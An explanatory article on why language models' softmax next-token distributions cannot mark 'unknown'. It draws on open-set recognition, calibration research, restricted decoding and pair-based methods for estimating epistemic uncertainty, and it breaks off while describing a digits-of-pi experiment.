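# Closed-vocabulary outputs and the missing unknown class in language model uncertainty

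## How classifiers and language models turn scores into probabilities

A language model is a program that continues a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments, and one of those entries becomes the next piece of the text. The probabilities add up to one whatever the text is about, and no entry on the list means "I have no knowledge of this". Image-recognition systems have a similar gap, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a fox as one or the other. Vision researchers have worked on this problem, which they call open-set recognition, for more than a decade, and some of their methods have since been used in work on language models. Whether those methods suit language models depends on what the probabilities mean, which depends on how a network computes them.

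### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. When the classifier is a neural network, its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be negative and has no upper limit, and the logits for one input need not add up to any particular value.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

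pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a network that distinguishes three animals is given a picture and produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits add up to 11.107, and dividing each one by that sum gives the probabilities below.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
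| Dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every class on the list some probability, however absurd the class is for the picture. Only the gaps between logits affect the result, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) writes softmax with a multiplier on the logits that controls how sharp the distribution is. At zero, every class gets an equal share, and as the multiplier grows, the top class's probability approaches 1. Doubling the three logits above to 4, 2 and 0 raises the cat's probability from 0.665 to 0.867 without changing the order of the classes.

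The last column of the table shows the cross-entropy loss, which training is designed to reduce. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, so it is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. After each example, training adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the push on each logit is the difference between the probability the network assigned and the target probability, which is one for the correct class and zero for the rest. If the picture shows a cat, the push is 0.335 upward on the cat's logit, 0.245 downward on the dog's and 0.090 downward on the rabbit's.

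### A classifier over tokens

Language models compute probabilities the same way, but over many more classes, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The classes are tokens, which include words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. The network turns the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A final matrix maps the vector to one logit per token, and softmax converts the logits into the next-token distribution.

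The program then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), the loop ends when the text reaches a preset length or the model generates a special end-of-sequence token. A language model is therefore a classifier applied once per position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

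Thrampoulidis (2024) points out in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that the same text can occur many times in a language model's training data with different continuations. His example is "She is excellent at her role as a", which could be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. This bears on uncertainty and differs from image classification, where a training photograph normally has a single label.

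Training with cross-entropy moves the model's probabilities towards those frequencies. Suppose the phrase occurs ten times in the training text, six times before "doctor", three times before "lawyer" and once before "reviewer". A model that assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.898, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an average loss of 1.26. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the observed continuations, which measures how varied they are, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match their frequencies. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this as a lemma, showing that the best predictor for a fixed context is the histogram of what came next.

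Real models only partly reach this target. Softmax cannot give a token exactly zero probability, so a model can only approach zero for words that never follow a phrase. A larger difficulty is that most long passages occur at most once in the training text. For those, the model has almost no histogram to match, and its output depends on how it generalises from similar passages. The target also reflects what people wrote, whether true or false, so a widespread misconception has a high frequency too.

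### Calibration

A useful by-product of matching frequencies is calibration, which means that a predictor's stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

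*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training tends to produce a weak form of calibration. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the outputs it rates above some threshold, the loss can be lowered by multiplying their probabilities by a suitable factor and rescaling so that all probabilities still sum to one. Training would already have made this adjustment if the model were flexible enough to allow it.

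The evidence mostly agrees, at least for base models, meaning models that have learned only to predict text. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording, and found nearly all base models well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation, a later training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worsened calibration. Step-by-step reasoning did too, making base models underconfident on mathematics problems, although they were calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

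Less is known about the calibration of commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, and it does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives each day of the year a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday is well calibrated without knowing anything about that person's birthday.

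### Closed and open sets

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that nearly all tests of recognition systems had been "closed set", meaning that every class in the test was already known in training. A closed-set classifier must assign each input to one of its training classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give an example of the resulting errors, a network that labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. An open-set classifier must label inputs from known classes correctly and reject all others. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier would have to label cats and dogs but reject a fox. To do this, Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, estimates a probability for an extra "unknown" class.

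The classes a classifier should reject are of two kinds. Known unknowns have examples in the training data, and unknown unknowns have none. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes an experiment with both. The researchers trained a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits and included handwritten letters as examples of things that are not digits. The letters were known unknowns. One common way to use such examples is to add a background class, an extra output that stands for "none of the above". At test time the researchers presented characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, which were unknown unknowns because none had appeared in training.

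Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls a class a known unknown if the model allows for its existence, with or without training examples. Dhamija and colleagues use the term more narrowly. Their definition is more useful for comparing methods because it depends on what data a method needs.

A related term, out-of-distribution input, means any input unlike the training data. The fox is one example, and so is a drawing of a dog if the network was trained only on photographs, even though "dog" is one of its classes. In language models, the term usually applies to prompts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and may draw wrong answers for that reason.

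### Chance and ignorance

Probabilities can express two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, remains however much one learns, because several outcomes can occur, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is the part that more data or knowledge would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin, but could remove this uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary (it means head).

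Both sorts can be present at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that you have tossed only a few times. You are unsure both how the next toss will land and whether the coin is fair. A thousand tosses would nearly remove the second doubt but leave the first unchanged.

The boundary between the two is less firm than these examples suggest, because which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what one is allowed to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a classifier has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. With only the first measurement, the uncertainty in the overlap looks like chance, and more examples would not remove it, but adding the second measurement would.

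Two prompts show the same distinction in language models. Given "The coin landed on", a good model will divide most of its probability between "heads" and "tails", and further training could hardly improve on that. Given "The mayor of Quennelby is called", where Quennelby is an invented town, the model still returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities still add up to one, although there is no mayor to name. If it gives one half to "John" and one half to "Maria", the numbers are the same as for the coin, but the situation is like that of a person guessing at "kichwa", or worse, since neither answer is right. This raises the question of whether a normalised next-token distribution can represent the absence of knowledge and, if it falls short, which remedies from image recognition carry over.

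The complaint that language models have no way to register "unknown" runs together four separate diagnoses:

- The list of outcomes is incomplete, because no token in it stands for a lack of knowledge.
- Normalising discards the size of the scores, and with it a possible sign of how much support an answer had.
- One distribution merges ignorance with chance, so that the same probabilities can describe either.
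- Training gives the model no reason to admit ignorance, for instance when a test awards "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

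## What "unknown" means when the vocabulary can spell any answer

The cat-and-dog network has no correct label for a fox. More pictures of cats and dogs would not help, because the network needs another class. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) require an open-set network to also output a score for whether the image belongs to any known class, which is the only output that can be right for the fox.

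The entries in a language model's vocabulary are building blocks for answers rather than classes. Byte-level byte pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that every string therefore has an encoding, and that most current open models use this method or one that falls back to bytes. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000, and both can write "Quennelby".

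Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so every finite string has some probability, including the correct answer to any question that has one. If a question has no answer, like the one about Quennelby's mayor, the correct response is a sentence that says so, and the vocabulary can spell that too. No single token stands for ignorance, but the vocabulary can spell "I don't know". The model lacks knowledge of which string is right, and further training could supply that knowledge without changing the list of outputs. The diagnosis that the list of outcomes is incomplete therefore fits the fox much better than it fits a language model writing freely.

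When a softmax layer's input vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, some tokens can be unable to rank first, whatever the text. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 models for such tokens. They found them in 13 translation models and in none of the seven language models. All the tokens they found were infrequent and noisy.

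### The unk symbol

Older language models did have an output called "unknown". They predicted whole words from a fixed list, and new text always contained words not on it. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, which was to replace rare words in the training text with a special symbol, unk, and to do the same at test time with any word outside the vocabulary.

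*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) describes a common method, which is to replace every word that occurs only once in the training text with unk. In one of the toy texts Neubig uses to explain word counts, one sentence ends with "from pittsburgh" and another with "from utah". Each place name occurs once, and "from" occurs nowhere else. After the replacement, unk always follows "from", so a model that counts word pairs gives unk a probability of 1 in that position, confidently predicting that a rare word comes next.

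Predicting unk does not identify the rare word, so Neubig multiplies the probability of unk by a second probability for the word itself. For a class exercise, he suggests setting this second probability to one in ten million, assuming English has ten million words.

Leaving out that second factor can make a poor model look excellent. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Ueberla (1994), in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, considered a model trained on no text. Its vocabulary contains only the unknown symbol, to which it gives a probability of 1. Every word of the test text counts as that symbol, so the model reaches a perplexity of 1, the best possible score.

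Ueberla also measured the effect on a working model, trained on 50,000 words of newspaper text. About 14% of the words in the test text were outside its vocabulary. The model's perplexity was about 260 when all of these words counted as one symbol, and about 46,000 when the model had to distinguish them by spelling, character by character. With the single symbol, the model's scores even got worse as the training text grew. Ueberla attributed this to the changing list of outcomes, since a larger vocabulary meant that fewer words counted as the single symbol, which was easy to predict.

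*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) compared only models that predict the entire string and "cannot cheat by predicting only UNK". One kind used subwords, which split "exoskeleton" into "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton". Because the subwords include the whole alphabet, they can spell any new word written in it. A character missing from the training text could still be unknown, and most of the 143,859 characters in version 13.0 of the Unicode standard never occur in a training text. Models that use bytes avoid this problem because bytes can encode every character. There were also practical reasons to give up UNK. Mielke and colleagues note that the symbol is unacceptable in generated text, and that languages that form words freely have too many rare words to remove.

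The unk token has always meant that a word is outside the vocabulary, not that the model lacks a fact. Suppose a model's training text repeatedly says that a town's mayor is called Featherstonehaugh, but the name is outside its vocabulary. Then unk is the correct prediction. If someone asks the model for a stranger's birthday, unk would be wrong even though the model never learned the date, because the answer consists of a month and a number, which are common words. Despite its similar name, the [IDK] token that researchers later added to some vocabularies does stand for lack of knowledge.

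### Three kinds of unknown

People call at least three different situations "unknown", and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

One meaning of "unknown" is that the correct label is missing from the classifier's list, as when a bicycle appears and a classifier of street scenes has no class for it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the bicycle as its example of semantic shift, the arrival of a new category. A language model that writes freely has no real counterpart to this problem, because it can write "bicycle" even if the word was rare in training.

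"Unknown" can also mean that the input is unfamiliar. The same classifier may have been trained on daytime pictures and then have to label pictures taken at night. The right label is on the list, but the pictures look different and accuracy may fall. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* calls this covariate shift. A comparable test for a language model would be to ask for the capital of France with every word of the question spelled backwards. The answer is well known, and only the form of the question is unfamiliar.

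The third is an unlearned fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Questions about birthdays are common, and the model could have written any date in the year. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday cannot work it out from other people's.

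Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this should happen, using a statistic that Ueberla had used for words. Ueberla set the probability of the unknown symbol with Turing's formula, which takes the share of the training text made up of words seen only once. There were 4,637 such words in a text of 50,000, so the symbol received about 9%. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to facts, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Ueberla's model assigned the probability of unseen words to the unknown symbol, but a language model that hasn't learned to write "I don't know" assigns the corresponding probability to particular dates, nearly all of them wrong.

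Open-set recognition addresses only unlisted labels, whereas out-of-distribution detection also covers changes in low-level image features, as Vaze and colleagues point out. In one standard open-set benchmark, researchers train a network on six of the ten handwritten digits and use the other four as unknowns.

The birthday question contains no new category for such a method to find. A novelty detector could catch an obscure person's name if that name is new to the model. But if the training text mentions someone often and never gives their birthday, the name and the date are both familiar, and only the link between them is missing.

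### Restricting a language model to a few labels

Language models do become closed-set classifiers when developers use them to sort texts into categories. To make sure that the model answers with a permitted label, the program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity and applies softmax to what remains. This has the same effect as taking the labels' original probabilities and dividing each by their sum. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls that sum the feasible mass and writes it as α:

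restricted probability of a label = original probability of the label / α

Suppose a program that must label product reviews "positive" or "negative" receives a train timetable. The model assigns 0.008 to "positive", 0.002 to "negative" and 0.99 to other tokens. The feasible mass is 0.01, so the restricted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A real review with original probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18 would produce the same pair. Like the fox, the timetable fits none of the allowed answers, but here the decoding procedure created the closed set by excluding the tokens in the full vocabulary that held nearly all the probability.

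Schaeffer and Koyejo measure what is lost by splitting the negative log probability of a correct answer, in bits, into a format term for answering with one of the options, a decision term for choosing the correct option, and a rendering term for its exact wording. The format term is the negative logarithm of the feasible mass. If "positive" were the expected answer for the timetable, the format term would be 6.6 bits and the decision term 0.3 bits. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on how probability is divided among the options, so a change in the format term does not affect it.

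The feasible mass, which is the total probability on the listed labels, is an obvious candidate for the extra score that open-set recognition requires. Restricted decoding computes the label probabilities but discards this total. It would be a noisy score, though, because it can be low for reasons unrelated to whether a label fits. A low value may mean only that the model would have started with "The answer is". In a toy example in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, where most of the steps concerned formatting, the feasible mass stayed below 0.53 throughout and was near zero for the early tokens.

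Synonyms can also make probabilities misleading when a model is restricted to a fixed list of answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this with the question "Who barks?". A model assigns 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat", but only "dog" and "cat" are permitted. When the probabilities are rescaled over those two answers, "cat" wins with 0.57, although words for a dog originally had 0.6 in total.

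*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that competing wordings cannot change the winner if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the barking example, 0.3 lies outside and the gap is 0.1, so the winner could change. Even when the winner cannot change, its confidence may be unreliable. Rescaling the options to sum to 1 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the missing 0.2 stood for.

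*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) handles labels that take several tokens, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined", by arranging them in a tree and applying softmax at each branching point to the permitted next tokens only. This guarantees that the label probabilities add up to one, however many classes there are.

Rescaling at every step can distort even the relative probabilities of permitted answers. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows this with strings of three binary digits. A model assigns equal probability to all eight strings, and the rule is that exactly one digit must be 1. The three permitted strings, 001, 010 and 100, should each have a probability of one third. But step-by-step decoding gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first digit. Only one permitted string starts with 1, so 100 receives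 one half and the other two receive a quarter each.

### Renormalisation bias

In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) called the overconfidence that results from discarding the probability of related words "renormalisation bias". They tested a correction on two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, using two collections of online comments. One was GoEmotions, which contains 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotion categories. The other was a set of ambiguous comments from Civil Comments, whose toxicity scores reflect disagreement among human raters.

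The proposed correction, semantic softmax, takes the 50 most probable tokens from the unrestricted distribution. It compares each token with each label using the cosine similarity of their output vectors in the model, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Related words tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A token's weight for a label is the amount by which their similarity exceeds 0.8, or zero if it doesn't. The label itself therefore has a weight of 0.2, and a word with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. The method multiplies each token's probability by its weight, adds up the results for each label and rescales the totals to sum to one.

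Calibration improved greatly. On GoEmotions, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.574 with ordinary restricted decoding to 0.069. On Civil Comments, it fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi. Classification improved slightly too. Qwen's macro-F1 on GoEmotions, which averages classification quality over the categories, rose from 0.229 to 0.267.

Human raters gave the comment "I would just mute this troll" an average toxicity of 0.700. Restricted decoding gave it 0.941, while semantic softmax gave it 0.716. Semantic softmax did not always bring the score closer to the human average. For "Perhaps not everyone is as grotesquely course as you!", the human average was 0.500, but the model's score rose from 0.547 to 0.590.

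It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the synonyms, because Badhe and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary restricted decoding, and any method that flattens an overconfident distribution would reduce the calibration error. Flattening alone would not change which label ranks first, so the better F1 scores suggest that the synonyms contribute something.

In a test of different similarity thresholds, however, calibration error rose from 0.115 at a threshold of 0.80 to 0.184 at 0.85, then stayed almost constant up to 0.95, presumably because hardly any related words still qualified. Even that higher error is far below the 0.395 to 0.574 of ordinary restricted decoding in the main comparison, so if the two tests used comparable data, much of the gain came from something other than the related words. Both models are small, and Badhe and colleagues did not test whether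 the effect persists in large ones.

Semantic softmax is also a closed-set method, because its results always add up to one over the permitted labels. Given the timetable, it would scale up whatever slight resemblance the top 50 tokens had to "positive" or "negative" and report a full distribution over the two. Badhe and colleagues present it as a way to recover aleatoric uncertainty, as when raters disagree about whether a comment is toxic, which is different from the problem of a text to which neither label applies. Reporting the feasible mass beside the label probabilities would give some sign that neither label applies, and adding a "none of these" label, as in open-set text classification, would give such texts their own output.

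## Can one normalised distribution express ignorance?

Restricting a language model to a few labels creates a problem of its own, but a model with its whole vocabulary available can also give two words a probability of one half each. The numbers do not show whether the half stands for chance or for ignorance. The argument that a next-token distribution can never show this has four premises:

1. At each position, the model produces one distribution over the next token.
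2. Softmax removes any constant that all the logits share, so the distribution keeps no record of how large they were.
3. The same half-and-half distribution is right both for a fair coin and for a question about which nothing is known.
4. The user sees only that distribution.

If all four claims hold, the user cannot tell ignorance from chance. The claims about softmax and the coin are true, though the one about softmax matters less than it seems. The other two are true of a single prediction, but a language model can make many predictions about the same question.

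### What softmax discards

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c). The same factor appears in the sum that softmax divides by, so it cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + … + exp(zₙ + c)) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The cat picture's logits of (2, 1, 0) therefore give the same probabilities as (12, 11, 10), although the exponentials add up to about 11 in one case and about 245,000 in the other. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a larger total to mean stronger support, for example that the network has seen more animals of that kind. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so both sets of logits have the same loss whatever the correct label is. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits also add up to zero. The total can still change during training because the logits depend on shared weights. Some researchers do treat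 logits as evidence, but only experiments can show whether the total tracks knowledge.

Even a network that reported the total would face the more basic problem that a single distribution contains too few numbers. The distribution for a coin toss is determined by one number, since the probability of tails is one minus the probability of heads. Stating both how likely heads is and how well supported that estimate is takes at least two.

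### The same half for chance and ignorance

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, people may be evenly split, or they may all say "rabbit" and the network has not had enough training data to learn this.

Calibration does not let a single distribution express ignorance. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated predictor gives heads 50% both when it knows that a coin is fair and when it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and nothing in the input shows which one is being tossed. If both are tossed equally often, half of all tosses land heads. The calibrated prediction is 50%, which is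 wrong by 40 percentage points for either coin. Cross-entropy training rewards predicting this average. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that a predictor that outputs one distribution can express chance, but not its lack of knowledge about how close that distribution is to the true one.

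Under some theories of uncertainty, someone who knows nothing about a coin should not give heads a probability of one half. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assigns belief to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. For a coin known to be fair, half the belief goes to heads and half to tails. For total ignorance, all of it goes to the set "heads or tails" and none to either outcome alone. Each outcome then has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, whereas for the fair coin both values are 0.5. Theories of imprecise probability similarly represent ignorance by the range of probabilities from 0 to 1, and the fair coin by the single probability 0.5.

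The main reason for rejecting the uniform distribution is that it depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a digit from zero to nine, and you have no idea how anyone chose it. Spreading probability evenly over the ten digits gives each one 0.1. Four of the digits have English names with four letters (zero, four, five and nine), so a four-letter name gets 0.4. But you know just as little about the length of the name, which can be three, four or five letters. Spreading probability evenly over the lengths gives a four-letter name 0.333, and splitting that evenly among the four digits gives nine 0.083. Both distributions are meant to represent ignorance, yet they assign nine different probabilities. Evidence theory avoids the contradiction because the set of all possibilities stays the same however one divides it.

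This problem is extreme in language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives a one-token answer a probability of one in 100,000 and a two-token answer one in ten billion, so it strongly favours short answers. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "dog" and "puppy", which distorts how uncertain the model appears to be about the answer itself.

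*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared the entropy of a model's raw probabilities for a set of candidate words with the entropy of the exact distribution over the scientific states behind them. The correlation was −0.001. Grouping the words by meaning and calibrating the result raised it to 0.742. A flat distribution over tokens is therefore a poor sign of ignorance about the answer, even before considering whether it might reflect chance instead.

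### One bet and several

Bayesians can reply that a single number is enough for a single bet. Suppose a ticket costs q and pays 1 if a coin lands heads. If the coin's true chance of heads is θ, the expected gain is θ − q. For someone unsure about θ, the expected gain is the average of its possible values minus q, however widely those values spread. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair and someone who has no idea about its bias should therefore both pay up to 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that a system might deliver the averaged prediction, called the predictive posterior distribution, as its prediction. Deciding whether to answer one question can be a bet of this kind, and then a calibrated probability of being right is enough.

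The usual way to describe uncertainty about a coin's bias is a Beta distribution, a second-order distribution whose two parameters, α and β, behave like counts of heads and tails. (The Dirichlet distribution extends it to more than two outcomes.) The predicted probability of heads is α / (α + β), and each observed head adds one to α. Beta(1,1) treats every possible bias as equally plausible, while Beta(1000,1000) puts nearly all its weight on biases between 0.47 and 0.53. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, but if it lands heads, the probability for the second toss rises to 2/3 under Beta(1,1) and stays close to 0.5 under Beta(1000,1000).

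| Prediction | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1000,1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the second toss, after one head | 0.667 | 0.5002 |
| Heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads | 0.917 | 0.5025 |
| Two heads in two tosses | 0.333 | 0.2501 |

The two distributions give the same probabilities for the first toss, but they differ in how much its result changes the probabilities for later tosses. Suppose you can bet £1 at even odds on either side of the second toss. If you haven't seen the first toss, you expect to break even under both distributions. If you have seen it and bet on the same side, you expect to gain 33p under Beta(1,1) but only 0.05p under Beta(1000,1000). So someone who knows nothing about the coin should pay up to 33p to see the first toss, while someone who knows the coin is close to fair should pay almost nothing.

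The variance missing from the single-toss prediction can be calculated from the prediction for two tosses together. If the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Subtracting this from the last row of the table gives a variance of 0.083 for Beta(1,1) and 0.000125 for Beta(1000,1000). The single-toss prediction cannot show ignorance because it covers only one toss, not because it is normalised. The probabilities of the four possible pairs of results also add up to one.

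Osband and colleagues make the same point with two labels for the rabbit-duck drawing. If people are evenly split, each of the four pairs of labels has a probability of 0.25, and learning the first label does not change the prediction for the second. If the network merely lacks data about a drawing that everyone sees the same way, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 0.5 and the mixed pairs have a probability of zero. Osband and colleagues also prove that a system can have a low loss on single predictions and still choose no better than random guessing in some decision problem, whereas a low enough loss on joint predictions leads to nearly optimal choices in any such problem.

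Predictions for ever longer sequences of results determine the whole second-order distribution, while predictions for a pair give only its mean and variance. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, which states that an exchangeable sequence, meaning one whose order does not affect its probability, behaves like repeated draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses this idea to define a series of increasingly strict calibration standards. The first requires a predictor to be calibrated for one label per input, and the kth requires it to match the observed distribution of sets of k labels.

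The Beta family also shows a drawback of representing ignorance by the full range from 0 to 1. If every Beta distribution is allowed at the start, the prediction after one head is (α + 1) / (α + β + 1), which can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because β has no upper limit. The same is true after a thousand heads, so the range never narrows. Allowing only distributions with α + β = 2 solves this problem. The predictions still range from 0 to 1 at first, but one head narrows them to between 0.333 and 1. Learning therefore requires some commitment in advance about how much a single observation counts.

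### Joint predictions from a language model

A language model produces one distribution at each position, but that distribution depends on the preceding text, which may already contain an answer to the question. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a joint prediction. *JoLT* (2025) uses this product rule to predict several columns of a table jointly, scoring each value given the ones before it. For the coin, one could score "heads" after "The coin landed on", then add a result to the text and score "heads" for the next toss.

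The premise that the user sees only one distribution fails for the same reason. Anyone who can put an answer into the prompt and query the model again can get a second prediction that depends on the first. Someone who only reads a chatbot's reply sees less than one distribution, since the reply is one sample from many distributions.

Joint predictions also matter when the questions differ. For language agents on long tasks, *LAMB* (2026) keeps several weighted hypotheses about facts the agent has not observed. Suppose one hypothesis is that a key is in the drawer, another is that it is in the box, and each has a weight of 0.5. Predicting each place separately gives 0.5, and multiplying the two predictions gives a 25% chance that the key is in both. Multiplying within each hypothesis before averaging gives the correct answer, zero.

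None of this guarantees that a language model's joint predictions are good. The probabilities in *JoLT* may depend on the order of the columns, in which case the sequence is not exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem does not apply. Experiments have to establish whether a change in the second prediction signals ignorance.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues trained models to make the second prediction properly. They collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two experts. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first, which they call cheating. If the model already has the right distribution, seeing the first answer cannot improve its prediction of the second, just as a student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper.

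The amount of cheating gives an estimate of the model's error. If p is the probability of an answer and p′ is its probability once the model has seen that same answer, then

estimated squared error = p × (p′ − p)

For the two indistinguishable coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, p is 0.5 and p′ is 0.82. The formula gives 0.16, and its square root, 0.4, is the distance between the prediction and either coin's true bias. For a coin known to be fair, p and p′ are both 0.5 and the estimate is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, this quantity equals the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones. The proof makes no assumptions about the true distribution. With only one answer per question, no method can measure that gap in general without assumptions of that kind.

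They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in which more than 50 people had assigned each photograph to one of ten classes. The task was to predict what share of people chose each class. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error. The ensemble is eight separately trained networks, and it estimates its error from how much they disagree. An epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced, is a small add-on network with an extra random input. Variation in the output as that input changes indicates ignorance.

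| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimated error did not change. The best pair-trained network estimated its own error to within 0.003 on both tasks and was as accurate as the ensemble on the standard task.

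In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training responses were random true statements about the digit, such as that it is even or how it is spelled. Each request therefore had many correct responses, so a low probability for one of them did not in itself mean that the model had not learned the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training than late ones, so the model did not learn many of the late digits.

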